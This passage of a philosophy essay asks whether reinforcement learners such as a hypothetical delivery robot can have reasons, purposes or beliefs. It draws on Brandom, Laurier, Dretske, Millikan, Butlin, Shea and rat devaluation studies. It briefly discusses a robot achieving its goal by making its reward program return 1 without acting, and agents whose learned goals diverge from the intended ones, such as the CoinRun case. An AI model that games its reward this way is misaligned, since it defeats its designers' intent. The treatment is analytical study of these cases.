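| 4. Ben replies that the voice came from the answering machine, and that the customer's calendar says Leeds | Same commitments. Still entitled to having heard the voice, but no longer to her first claim | Also committed to what he said about the machine and the calendar, and entitled to both by default. Entitled to his first claim, which the calendar supports |
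| 5. Ann withdraws her first claim | No longer committed to it. Still committed and entitled to having heard the voice. Entitled to repeat Ben's claim on his authority | Same as before |

After Ben's challenge in the second move, both he and Ann need a reason for their claims, because the claims are incompatible and each is supported only by default. Someone who repeated Ann's claim after the first move could have answered a challenge by referring the challenger to Ann, but not once she withdraws.

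After the fourth move, Ann is still committed to the claim that the customer is in her office, but she is not entitled to it. She stays in that position until she finds a better reason or withdraws the claim. The robot's table of action values has no counterpart to this position, because its single number for a left turn does not distinguish what the robot is committed to from whether it is entitled to it.

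The rules also leave Ann to decide how to repair her position. Brandom gives the example of a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli*, which should not turn purple under a certain stain, and then sees it turn purple. The rules imply that she can't be entitled to both conclusions, but she has to work out whether to distrust the account of the symptoms or the staining. The Q-learning rule, by contrast, prescribes an exact change after every step.

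### Why other people must keep the score

Ann also keeps a score for herself, but Brandom argues that this isn't enough, because if she were committed to whatever she took herself to be committed to, she could never be wrong about it. Thomas Fossen sets out the distinction this argument needs in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*. A speaker *acknowledges* a commitment when she attributes it to herself, and *undertakes* one when she does something that entitles other people to attribute it to her. People undertake more than they acknowledge because they overlook some consequences of their claims.

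Scorekeepers also draw on facts that the speaker may not know. In an example of Fossen's, a student says that whoever wrote the assigned reading considers justice the first virtue of social institutions. A listener who knows that John Rawls wrote the reading will take her to have said something about Rawls, even if she has never heard of him. The listener therefore keeps two accounts of what follows from her claim, one based on what she believes and the other on what the listener takes to be true. From the listener's standpoint, a difference between the two accounts is what it means for her to have missed something or made a mistake.

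Trusting a witness is social in the same way. Brandom says that, for Cal, treating Ben as a reliable reporter of red things means accepting that if Ben is committed to the claim that something is red, Cal may infer that it is red and claim so too. Cal can still decline to draw that inference in a particular case, for example when he knows that the lighting is odd and Ben doesn't.

The argument requires at least two perspectives, but it may not require two people. Ann might find a note she wrote last week saying that the customer never works on Fridays, and see that it conflicts with what she thinks now. She would then be keeping score on her earlier self. A follower of Brandom can answer that she is free to settle the conflict however she likes, and that nobody is in a position to tell her she settled it badly. That answer assumes that a standard binds a person only if others can hold her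 to it, which someone who believes in solitary reasons will deny.

### Brandom on artificial intelligence

Brandom still allows that a machine could talk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), the third lecture of his series *Between Saying and Doing*, he accepts the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing. If nobody could tell a machine from a human speaker in conversation, however long and wide-ranging, Brandom sees no point in denying that it is really talking. His doubts are about how anyone could build such a machine. Traditional defenders of artificial intelligence held that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules. Brandom considers the symbols a distraction and asks whether the ability to speak can be broken down into simpler abilities.

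He gives the name "pragmatic AI" to the claim that it can. The claim is true only if an algorithm can combine some set of basic abilities into the ability to use a language, and a creature or device without a language can have each of those abilities. Without the second condition the claim would be trivial, because speech could be "broken down" into itself. Long division meets the corresponding conditions, because an algorithm builds it out of multiplication and subtraction, and a child can learn both before learning to divide. Wiggling a finger probably doesn't, since people don't do it by doing something else.

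Brandom's argument against pragmatic AI is about updating, which means adjusting one's other beliefs when one belief changes. He allows that people do this more or less well, but someone who couldn't do it at all would not understand what she was saying. The effect of a new belief depends on everything else she believes, so for each inference she relies on, she must be able to tell which new facts would undermine it and which she can ignore.

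Language makes this harder, because anyone who has a language can describe endlessly many properties. Brandom borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who calls a particle a "fridgeon" if and only if Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, every floor in the world consists of fridgeons. A person about to cross a room has to ignore this and countless facts like it, because she could never check them all. But she can't put fridgeons on a list of things that never matter, because somebody can always construct a case in which they do, such as a bet about Fodor's fridge.

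Brandom continues that a creature can ignore only what it can attend to, and that no creature without language can attend to fridgeons. He therefore sees no reason to expect that an algorithm could build the ability to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones out of abilities those creatures have. He admits that he has no conclusive argument, and this last step is the weak one. Someone who can only multiply and subtract can't divide, yet division can be built from multiplication and subtraction. Similarly, an ability that no creature without language has might still be built entirely from abilities that don't require language. In a footnote, Brandom calls the step delicate and rests it partly on our having no idea how to build the ability, but that was the state of engineering in 2007 and engineers could change it.

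If algorithms were the only way to get from one ability to another, the argument would wrongly imply that infants cannot learn to speak. Brandom answers that training is another way. People who can draw horses can perhaps learn to draw human faces, even if nobody can list the steps that would assemble the second skill from the first. With an algorithm, we can say in advance exactly what the learner must do besides exercising the basic abilities, and we can work out whether that is enough without running an experiment, whereas we have to test training on a particular kind of creature to find out whether it works. Brandom describes the basic unit of training as a stimulus, a response by the trainee, the trainer's response to that, and a resulting change in the trainee's dispositions.

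If a reward replaces the trainer's response, this also describes one step of reinforcement learning. Brandom's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that reward could train a machine to talk. It is directed at programs in which programmers spell out how to speak, whereas in a learning program they spell out how to train. Brandom draws a similar distinction when he discusses schools. An algorithm can specify which lessons and tests will get pupils from counting to adding without being the method the pupils use to add.

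With machines, however, the two routes are hard to separate. A trained neural network produces its outputs by simple arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do without having a language. If such a network could really talk, an algorithm would have combined non-linguistic abilities into speech, and pragmatic AI would be true, even if nobody could have written the algorithm down before the training. So Brandom can't easily accept a trained network as a speaker and also hold on to his argument from updating. He has to choose only if some network, such as a language model, really keeps score.

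### Laurier's doubt about commitment

Brandom wants to explain reasons in terms of commitments and entitlements, so both must already be normative. Daniel Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. But whatever is obligatory is also permitted, whereas Ann, after the fourth move, is committed to a claim she isn't entitled to. A commitment also doesn't seem to supply a reason. A man who has said he will kill his neighbour is in one sense committed to doing it, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it in the sense that an entitlement would.

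Laurier's main argument concerns the inference from "the sky is red" to "the sky is not blue". On Brandom's account, anyone committed to the first claim is committed to the second. Laurier points out that nobody could fail to comply with this, so the link between the two commitments is a necessity and not something a person can get right or wrong. She can go wrong only in what she acknowledges. It would be irrational, for example, to acknowledge that the sky is red but refuse to acknowledge that it isn't blue.

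He therefore suggests starting from relations between acts of acknowledgement rather than from statuses. This would create a problem for Brandom, because acknowledging a claim is already an intentional act, and such acts are among the things he hoped to explain using statuses.

Brandom could reply by drawing on another text, where he describes the responsibility that comes with a judgement as responsibility for a task. A person who makes a judgement can be assessed on how well she draws its consequences, finds reasons for it and rejects what is incompatible with it. On this reading, the norm lies in what a commitment requires people to do. After Ben's challenge, Ann owes a reason, and she can fail to give one. The man who announces a murder is also answerable for his plan, and since he can't show that he is entitled to it, he ought to give it up. In the sky example, the second commitment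 follows automatically, but it brings duties that a person can neglect, such as answering somebody who says the sky is blue.

A newer formulation, in Brandom's *Reasoning and Representing* (2025), moves some way towards Laurier. On its definition, one claim implies another if nobody can be entitled to accept the first while rejecting the second. People can accept that the sky is red while rejecting that it is not blue, but they should not, so there is now a norm that somebody could violate. But the definition relies on entitlement, which Laurier finds ambiguous too. If a match is dry, that is a reason to think it will light when struck, but if it is also extremely cold, that is a reason to think it won't. A person can thus be entitled to a claim in the sense of having some reason for it, but not in the sense of having enough reason. Cal's score used the second sense, on the assumption that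 Cal could tell how much reason is enough.

The dispute bears on who could have reasons. A castaway who accepted that the sky is red and rejected that it is not blue would be irrational even with nobody there to notice. So if relations between acknowledgements are more basic, the norm she violates does not obviously depend on other people. A machine would then need to be able to accept and reject claims, but it might not need anyone to keep score on it.

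### Whether attitudes can create the norms that bind them

Brandom holds that commitments exist only because people treat one another as committed, and says that there were none before human beings. Yet a commitment is supposed to bind people whatever they think about it, and treating someone *as committed* seems to presuppose the status that this treatment is supposed to explain.

Fossen explains why two simple answers to the question of what determines a person's commitments fail. If her own attitudes determined them, there would be no difference between her being right about them and her thinking she was right. If the whole community's attitudes determined them, the community could never be wrong, although an individual could. The second answer also treats the community as if it were one large person with opinions of its own.

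According to Brandom, nobody's attitudes settle what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what others take to be correct from what is correct as far as she can tell, and she has to allow that the others make the same distinction about her. They all share the distinction, though they may disagree about where it falls. When Ann and Ben argue about the customer, Ann, Ben and Cal each keep a score, and no official score exists beyond those three. Each score separates what Ann acknowledges from what she is really committed to. Fossen concludes that no separate act creates a status. Commitments come into play as people hold one another to account, and he compares the practice to a contest in which the contestants also dispute what counts as playing well.

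This answers the charge of contradiction, because people's attitudes can sustain a practice of telling what is right from what only seems right without any of those attitudes determining what is right. The account is still circular, because it explains commitment by describing people who treat one another as committed, which doesn't help anyone who lacks the idea of commitment. But Brandom isn't trying to define norms in other terms, and circularity does less damage to an account of how attitudes and statuses depend on each other than it does to a definition.

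The drawback is that nobody can establish whether a group has norms just by recording its behaviour. Fossen gives the example of bricks, which bricklayers use without treating them as participants in bricklaying. People could invent a ritual in which they attributed beliefs to bricks, but whether the bricks would then be taking part depends on whether it is *appropriate* to treat them that way, which is another normative question. According to Brandom, a practice of justification, unlike the robot's thousand deliveries, has participants who themselves distinguish getting something right from seeming to.

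A defender of the robot may ask why Brandom can describe people in normative terms from the start, but we must first show that such terms fit the robot. Brandom's best answer is that, unlike a robot that has learned only where to take parcels, people who hold one another to account can also hold us to account, and can tell us when we are wrong about what someone is committed or entitled to.

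## Whether a learning history can supply a standard of correctness

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the sound contributed nothing. So a heart that stops pumping fails to do what hearts are for, and this would be true even if nobody had ever held anybody to account. The view that selection gives organs functions in this way is mainstream in the philosophy of biology, as Patrick Butlin notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Some philosophers extend it to thought and action. These functionalists hold that a history of selection or learning can give an animal, and perhaps a machine, standards of its own without any practice of justification.

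Critics of the many-patterns argument reject its assumption that learning from reward supplies only a record and some dispositions. A record lists which actions earned rewards, but the history also includes why those actions earned them.

### How reward could turn a signal into a reason

The philosopher Fred Dretske claimed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an agent gets its reasons from reinforcement.

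Dretske starts from the difference between an arm's rising and a person's raising it. As Ludwig (1993) describes the account in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, nerves and muscles explain why the arm rose. When we ask why the person raised it, we are asking about a process, and we want to know why something inside her causes the arm to move.

Dretske gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the *triggering cause*, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It does so because someone wired it to the heater, and Dretske calls that wiring the *structuring cause*. He claims that reasons explain behaviour by being its structuring causes.

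In an animal, reward can do the wiring. In Butlin's example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some pellets while exploring, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske's account sets three conditions, which the bird meets:

- an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment;
- the animal learns to produce a certain movement when it is in that state;
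- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

The state thereby acquires the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske counts it as a belief that red pellets are there. By his definition, a state indicates red pellets only if, given the background conditions, it guarantees that they are there, so indication alone cannot be wrong. But a state with the *function* of indicating can fail, just as a heart can. If a red button sets it off, the bird has a false belief. Dretske also identifies the bird's basic desire for food with its tendency to form such links when food follows. So the bird has a belief and a desire that together explain its pecking, although it has never given or asked for a reason.

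Ludwig objects that the state becomes a belief only once learning has linked it to pecking, so its being a belief can't explain why the link formed. The link formed because the state had *indicated* red pellets earlier. A defender could say that we mention the belief to point to this earlier fact, but Ludwig finds it puzzling that we would then talk about beliefs at all. The objection threatens Dretske's claim that the content of a reason explains behaviour, but it does much less harm to the claim that the state has a standard of correctness.

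Ludwig also argues that beliefs are too flexible for this model. If I believe you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or plot against you, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske allows for some of this flexibility. In a passage that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, he says a belief leads to a movement only "if the right motivational state is present", so a bird that isn't hungry need not peck. Ludwig thinks a belief's effect on behaviour should also depend on other beliefs, and he doubts that simple reinforcement could produce a state that works this way. His doubt is justified for the delivery robot, whose table holds a fixed value for each action in each state. It is weaker for a model-based robot, which could use the stored fact that left leads to the bay either to reach the bay or to avoid it.

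### Millikan's answer to Kripke

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Ruth Millikan (1990) uses history to answer the sceptic who asks why 125, and not 5, is the right answer to 68 + 57. She agrees with Kripke that no disposition makes an answer right. She proposes that to mean addition by "plus" is to have adding as one's purpose, and that a wrong answer is a failure to achieve that purpose. If having a purpose always involved representing it in the mind, the representation would need interpreting, and the regress of rules would begin again. So some purposes must be unexpressed, and Millikan argues that these are biological.

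Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place until a female passes, then turns away from her and flies straight to where their paths will cross. Biologists found that the turn follows a rule: take the angle of her image on his retina, subtract a tenth of the image's angular velocity, and add or subtract 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees a second, 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees. The fly probably doesn't consult any inner statement of this rule, but he has the mechanism because his ancestors caught females by following it.

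If no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees a second, the record also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the hoverfly rule except that the male stays put in that case. Millikan rejects the quoverfly rule because the exception does nothing to explain how males caught females, just as the colour of a red, fur-lined coat does nothing to explain how it keeps its owner warm.

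The answer would be the same if every male had a blind spot for those speeds. The quoverfly rule would then fit the flies' dispositions perfectly, but following it still wouldn't be their purpose, because staying put would never have helped any of them to reproduce. Likewise, a blind male has the purpose of chasing females without any disposition to do so. Purposes therefore allow a difference between what an agent will do and what it should do, which dispositions alone could not provide.

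Millikan admits that she relies on an objective difference between a simple rule and a rule with an exception added. David Lewis needs much the same assumption to prefer addition over quus. But Millikan can also appeal to causal history, which can decide between two equally simple rules.

Animals can also acquire purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will afterwards refuse anything that tastes the same. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat ever ate soap before. It has this purpose even if the illness was an infection and soap is harmless, because the inherited mechanism works by the rule "avoid the taste of whatever you ate before falling ill". A circus poodle rides a bicycle on purpose in the same sense, because dogs evolved an ability to learn ways of getting dinner and this dog learned to get it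 by riding.

### Goals and mere functions

Butlin accepts that learning can give rise to norms, but argues that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its training was *supervised*, meaning that the training procedure compared the network's output for each photograph with the correct label and adjusted the network accordingly. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to correlate with pandas and, because of that correlation, to cause the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it only performs a function, as a heart does, and pursues no goal.

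He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games by combining Q-learning with a neural network. DQN's feedback is the change in the game score, which doesn't show what the best move would have been. Its moves also affect what it sees next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph follows. A move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a high score later. Q-learning passes credit back to such moves, just as it raised the delivery robot's entry for driving down the corridor. DQN thus comes to make moves because of what they lead to. AlexNet's training would not have responded to such effects even if its answers had had them.

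Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two requirements. It must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and works to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. He holds that all and only agents in this sense have goals.

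| System | How it works | Butlin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | Learns where actions lead and what they earn, then looks several steps ahead | Agent |
| Monte Carlo control | Averages the total reward that followed each action over many runs | Agent |
| Reinforcement learner frozen after training | Keeps using the policy it learned | Agent |
| Planner | Finds the best policy from a model that a programmer supplied | Not an agent, because it doesn't learn |
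| Multi-armed bandit learner | Learns which of several options pays best while the situation stays the same | Generally not an agent, because it has no later inputs to influence |
| Supervised mimic | Learns from examples to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | Not an agent, because its own training ignored where moves lead |
| Language model trained only to predict the next word | Learns from existing text | Not an agent, for the same reason as the mimic |

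The last verdict doesn't apply to chatbots tuned with RLHF. Each token they produce changes the text they continue from, and the reward depends on the whole response, so Butlin's reasoning seems to support calling them agents.

The mimic is the hardest case to accept, because it could have exactly the same policy as the agent it copies. Butlin answers that agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent. Ludwig has the opposite intuition, that we would still explain a man's behaviour by his reasons if we learned he had come into existence five minutes ago. Butlin objects that theories based on what happens at the moment of action have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This objection will persuade only someone who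 already thinks the two differ in agency.

Butlin's conclusion is also more modest than Dretske's. He claims in this paper that reinforcement learners perform actions and are subject to norms, but he does not claim that they have reasons for what they do. He says his "goals" are not what a person has in mind when acting, nor what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. A robot that kept driving to the old bay out of habit could have a goal in his sense.

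### Customer, tap or reward

A functionalist can distinguish the identical robots from the two laboratories by what earned them rewards. One laboratory rewarded the customer's tap on the screen. Driving to the blue door earned rewards there because the customer was at the door to tap the screen, and the door could have been any colour. If she moves and the robot still drives to the blue door, it follows its usual rule but fails to do what the rule was for, like a hoverfly chasing a pebble. The other laboratory rewarded detecting a blue door, so the same trip is a success. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin fails by a standard its history set, because moving right had earned rewards only by leading to the coin.

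But the explanation has more links than this. When the customer taps the screen, the screen registers a touch, the program returns 1, and the entry in the table rises. The entry would have risen just the same if a passing child had tapped the screen. So "go where somebody taps" explains the learning at least as well as "go to the customer", and "do whatever makes the program return 1" explains it better still.

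In *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, Brandom (2001) describes this difficulty for theories based on reliable correlation. When a bell makes a dog salivate, the sound passes through the air, the eardrum and the auditory nerve, and each later link correlates more reliably with salivation than the one before. He adds that Millikan's theory has an advantage in an example from Dretske. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards there, away from oxygen that would poison them. The magnets' state correlates with north, with depth and with low oxygen. Millikan selects low oxygen, because reaching it kept the bacteria's ancestors alive.

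Applied to the robot, however, this test seems to select the reward, because the reward preserved the behaviour. Butlin accepts something close to this, since he explains an agent's goals in terms of greater reward over an episode. On this view, a robot that made its program return 1 without moving would achieve its goal perfectly, and the parcels would only ever have been a means to reward.

A functionalist can reply that every useful organ survives by contributing to reproduction, but hearts are for pumping because that is their particular contribution. Likewise, everything the robot has learned contributes to reward, and the left turn contributes by getting the robot to the customer. This is a good reason not to say that every learned action is simply for reward. But it doesn't settle whether the left turn is for reaching the customer or the tap, since it leads to both.

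A learning history also fails to determine which choice is correct when the rewarded object had two properties. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. If the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line, the agent's history doesn't make either choice correct. A simple agent's purposes may be less precise than our words for them. Dretske can't accept that so easily, because he needs the agent's state to have a definite content that explains what the agent does.

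### Whose purpose it is

The engineers chose the reward, so the robot's purpose may seem borrowed from them, as a clock's is from its maker. The "normative realists" described by Vaesen (2006) in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* would go further and say that the clock has no standard, because they hold that norms apply only to human agents. Vaesen argues against them that some norms concern artefacts.

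As Brandom explains, a general theory of thought that starts from designers' purposes is circular, because a designer's intention is itself a thought that things can live up to or fail to live up to. Natural selection has no intentions, so an explanation that starts from it avoids this circularity. The robot's case is mixed because consequences selected the left turn, but people decided which consequences would count.

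In a 1993 paper, Dretske denied that genuine artificial intelligence was possible. According to Butlin, he argued that intelligence requires learning and that what is artificial is not a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. If engineers build only the learner, its experience can still produce its behaviour.

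The canteen example also shows that a learned purpose can conflict with what the designers want. They meant the robot to serve customers, but its rewards came from the canteen, so by the functionalist's standard its trips are supposed to end at the canteen. A clock can't acquire a purpose against its maker's wishes in this way. Although a trainer chooses a circus poodle's tricks and treats, we don't conclude that the dog has no purposes of its own.

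The dog, though, wanted food before it met the trainer, while the robot had nothing to gain until somebody wrote its reward function. This difference matters on Millikan's account because a learned purpose derives from the purpose of the mechanism that does the learning, and the dog's mechanism evolved while engineers built the robot's.

Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Such a theory has to exclude some cases, because not everything that persists through its effects has a function. A gas hose may go on leaking because the fumes poison everyone who comes to repair it, but the leak's function is not to poison people. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. On this view, a learning robot's purposes don't depend on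 its designers' purposes, though its designers still decided what it would learn from. A dog doesn't choose how natural selection shaped it either. It isn't obvious why the designers' decision should make the robot's standard of correctness borrowed if natural selection doesn't make the dog's borrowed.

Desires might make the standard more clearly the robot's own. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that reinforcement learners with an actor and a critic can have them. On Tan's theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, which means producing a learning signal in response to it. Tan cites a study in which hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless. The study suggests that people can want what they don't enjoy, but it doesn't suggest that a learning signal is enough for wanting. Tan's theory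 and Dretske's account of basic desire also both imply that a robot loses its desires when engineers freeze its table, even though the robot goes on delivering parcels exactly as before.

### Failing and being mistaken

Functions appeal to philosophers of mind because a thing with a function can malfunction. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, notes that this possibility is thought to allow for misperception and false belief. But a thing can malfunction without being mistaken about anything, as when a heart stops or a robot's wheel slips.

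A purpose can also go unfulfilled when nothing has malfunctioned. The hoverfly that chases a pebble may be healthy, with eyes, nerves and muscles that work just as its ancestors' did. Such a failure need not be a mistake. A sperm's tail is for reaching an egg, and most sperm never reach one, but they are only unlucky. For the hoverfly to be mistaken, some state in it must represent the pebble *as* a female.

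On Dretske's account, the fly's state could misrepresent the pebble if its function were to indicate females. If its function is only to indicate small things moving at a certain speed, the fly is right about the pebble and unlucky that it wasn't a female. Brandom makes the same point about someone who takes an echidna for a porcupine. If her state represents "porcupine or echidna", she has made no error. Likewise, the robot at the blue door is mistaken if its state's function is to indicate the customer, but not if the function is to indicate the door. A functionalist must settle what the function is before anyone can tell a mistake from bad luck.

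### A purpose is not yet a reason to offer

An inferentialist can grant that the robot has a purpose, and so something to fail at, and still deny that it has a reason. If someone objects that the customer is in Leeds, the robot can't treat this as counting against its trip, because nothing it has learned connects being in Leeds with not being in the office. On Brandom's view, the robot's state isn't a belief, however much reward went into producing it, just as the parrot's squawk isn't a claim. Brandom doesn't dismiss the functionalist project, and he calls Millikan's version by far the most sophisticated. But he holds that believing something includes taking responsibility for how things are, which a bacterium swimming away from oxygen doesn't do.

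Ludwig raises a related worry that doesn't rely on inferentialism. When we explain an action by the agent's reasons, we say why it happened and also what could be said for it from the agent's point of view. He doubts that Dretske's account does enough to explain the second part. The engineers can learn from their logs why the robot turns left, but this doesn't show that there is anything to be said for turning left from the robot's point of view.

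Functionalists can answer that people who exchange reasons must already be able to respond to them correctly, and that getting this ability from further reasons would start a regress. Millikan concludes that explicit intentions rest on unexpressed biological purposes. If she is right, a practice of justification depends on norms that it did not create. Brandom agrees that explicit rules rest on something unstated, but he thinks it consists of norms implicit in social practice, and the regress argument is compatible with both views.

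Millikan also argues that agreement with a community cannot make a claim correct. In jackstraws, a player has to lift one straw from a pile without moving the others. A player can know the rules and still keep moving them, just as someone can speak perfect English and still say false things. This objection is strong against anyone who lets the community decide what is true, but much weaker against Brandom, who denies that anybody's attitudes settle what is correct.

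Papineau (1999) accepts that there are truths about how people ought to judge, but argues that these norms all derive from moral or personal ones, so they pose no special problem for a scientific view of the mind. This removes one reason to think that only a practice of justification could create norms of judgement. But it doesn't clearly help the robot, which would need values of its own for such norms to derive from.

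The functionalist's simplest reply is that the robot can have a reason even though it can't offer one. A thirsty animal that goes to a water hole can't defend its choice either, but Dretske would say that its belief about the water still explains why it went.

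## Acting for a reason without being able to state it

A thirsty animal may go to a water hole because it expects to find water there. Or it may go because earlier drinks left it with a tendency to walk that way when thirsty, even though nothing in it is about water. If only the second explanation is true, water explains how the animal got its tendency, but the animal does not go *in the light of* there being water. As long as the hole is full, the animal's behaviour fits both explanations, and it cannot say which is right.

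Psychologists separate the two by changing what the outcome is worth to the animal, without letting it connect the change with the action.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. To create each aversion, they let the rats eat the food and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but no food came.

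Adams and Dickinson found that rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than control rats. This held whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

Illness in general can't explain the difference between the groups, because the control rats had an equally strong aversion to the other food. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. They had learned at separate times that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and they combined the two without ever having experienced them together. If past food had merely strengthened a tendency to press, that tendency would have been equally strong in both groups.

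The result also appears without illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating another flavour.

It is less clear that the rats drew a conclusion from having been ill. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after a session with sugar water. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. The next day, the rats treated straight after the session performed the second action less often than the others, but they performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water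 again after the illness.

So the illness alone did not reduce the first action, and the rats had to taste the sugar water to find out that they now disliked it. Balleine and colleagues think actions close to the food depend on a more automatic process, in which expecting the food directly encourages or suppresses movement. If so, a drop in the last action before eating is weak evidence of acting for a reason, and a drop in an earlier action is better evidence. The rats in the 1981 experiment ate the spoiled pellets several times while acquiring the aversion, so they had the chance to learn how bad the pellets now tasted.

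### When an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams had tried a similar experiment in 1980 and failed. According to Andrew Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), Adams trained his rats for five days, and the aversion did not reduce their lever pressing until pressing earned the food again. He suspected that they had pressed the lever so often that it had become a habit. In 1982 he varied the training and gave half of each group the aversion.

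| Training | Did the aversion reduce pressing in the test without food? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for each press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one for each press | No |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 500 rewards, most of them for ten presses each on average | No |
| 100 rewards for pressing, plus enough free food to make 500 in all | No |

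The rats with 500 rewards had learned the aversion, since they too pressed less than rats without it once pressing earned the food again. But until then they kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat. The habit does not come only from repeating the action, because the last group in the table formed it despite earning no more rewards by pressing than the rats that stayed sensitive. Much of that group's additional experience was of the food alone.

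The reward schedule also matters. In a 1983 experiment that Andrew Nelson describes, rats stayed sensitive to the aversion if their rewards depended on how many times they pressed, but not if the rewards depended mainly on how much time had passed. Pressing faster brings more rewards under the first schedule but hardly any more under the second.

Long training does not always produce a habit, however. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for the same reward, one for much longer than the other, and making the reward unappealing reduced both actions equally. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, giving the rats an aversion to the food still reduced their pressing, although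 rats that can press continuously may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Half of the tones had passed without food. When Bouton's laboratory arranged for every tone to bring food, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its reward is predictable.

Habitual pressing can also become goal-directed again, for instance when food arrives unexpectedly or the rat is in a different place. Bouton concludes that habit learning inhibits the animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. So the same rat may press in the light of the food at one time and out of habit a month later, and the two presses will look the same.

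### Stored values and search

*Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the two kinds of pressing by two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner stores separately where each action leads, what outcome it finds there and how much that outcome is currently worth. To choose, it searches through possible sequences of actions and adds up what they would bring. There are soon too many sequences to search completely, so a learner can instead *cache* the result, storing a single value for each action. A model-free learner relies on these cached values, which take little computation to use but stay the same when the outcome an action leads to loses its worth.

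Suppose the delivery robot can turn left to deliver a parcel or right to deliver letters. In the model-free robot's table, the left turn has a value of 0.9 and the right turn 0.5. The customer then cancels the order, so delivering the parcel no longer earns a reward. Each trip to the left now lowers that turn's value by 10%, because the learning rate α is 0.1.

| Unrewarded trips | Value of turning left | Robot's next turn |
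|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | Left |
| 1 | 0.810 | Left |
| 2 | 0.729 | Left |
| 3 | 0.656 | Left |
| 4 | 0.590 | Left |
| 5 | 0.531 | Left |
| 6 | 0.478 | Right |

The robot with the table makes six useless trips before it changes its choice. A model-based robot stores that turning left delivers a parcel, worth 0.9, and turning right delivers letters, worth 0.5. When an engineer tells it that the parcel is worthless, it changes 0.9 to 0 and turns right on the next trip, because the letters now have the higher value. The rats with little training behaved like the model-based robot, and the overtrained rats behaved like the robot with the table.

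The comparison leaves out the fact that nobody told the rats the food was bad. Haas (2023) points out in *The Evaluative Mind* that a machine's designer decides what its rewards are, whereas an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to assign them a worth itself. The model-based robot responds correctly when the parcel's worth changes, but somebody else makes that change.

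According to Daw and colleagues, animals have both systems, and the one with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. Cached values need a lot of experience to become reliable. Search makes better use of limited experience, but is inaccurate when the animal has to skip some of the possible sequences. This would explain why long training in a simple task favours habit, and why animals stay sensitive in tasks with several actions and outcomes, as Colwill and Rescorla's rats did.

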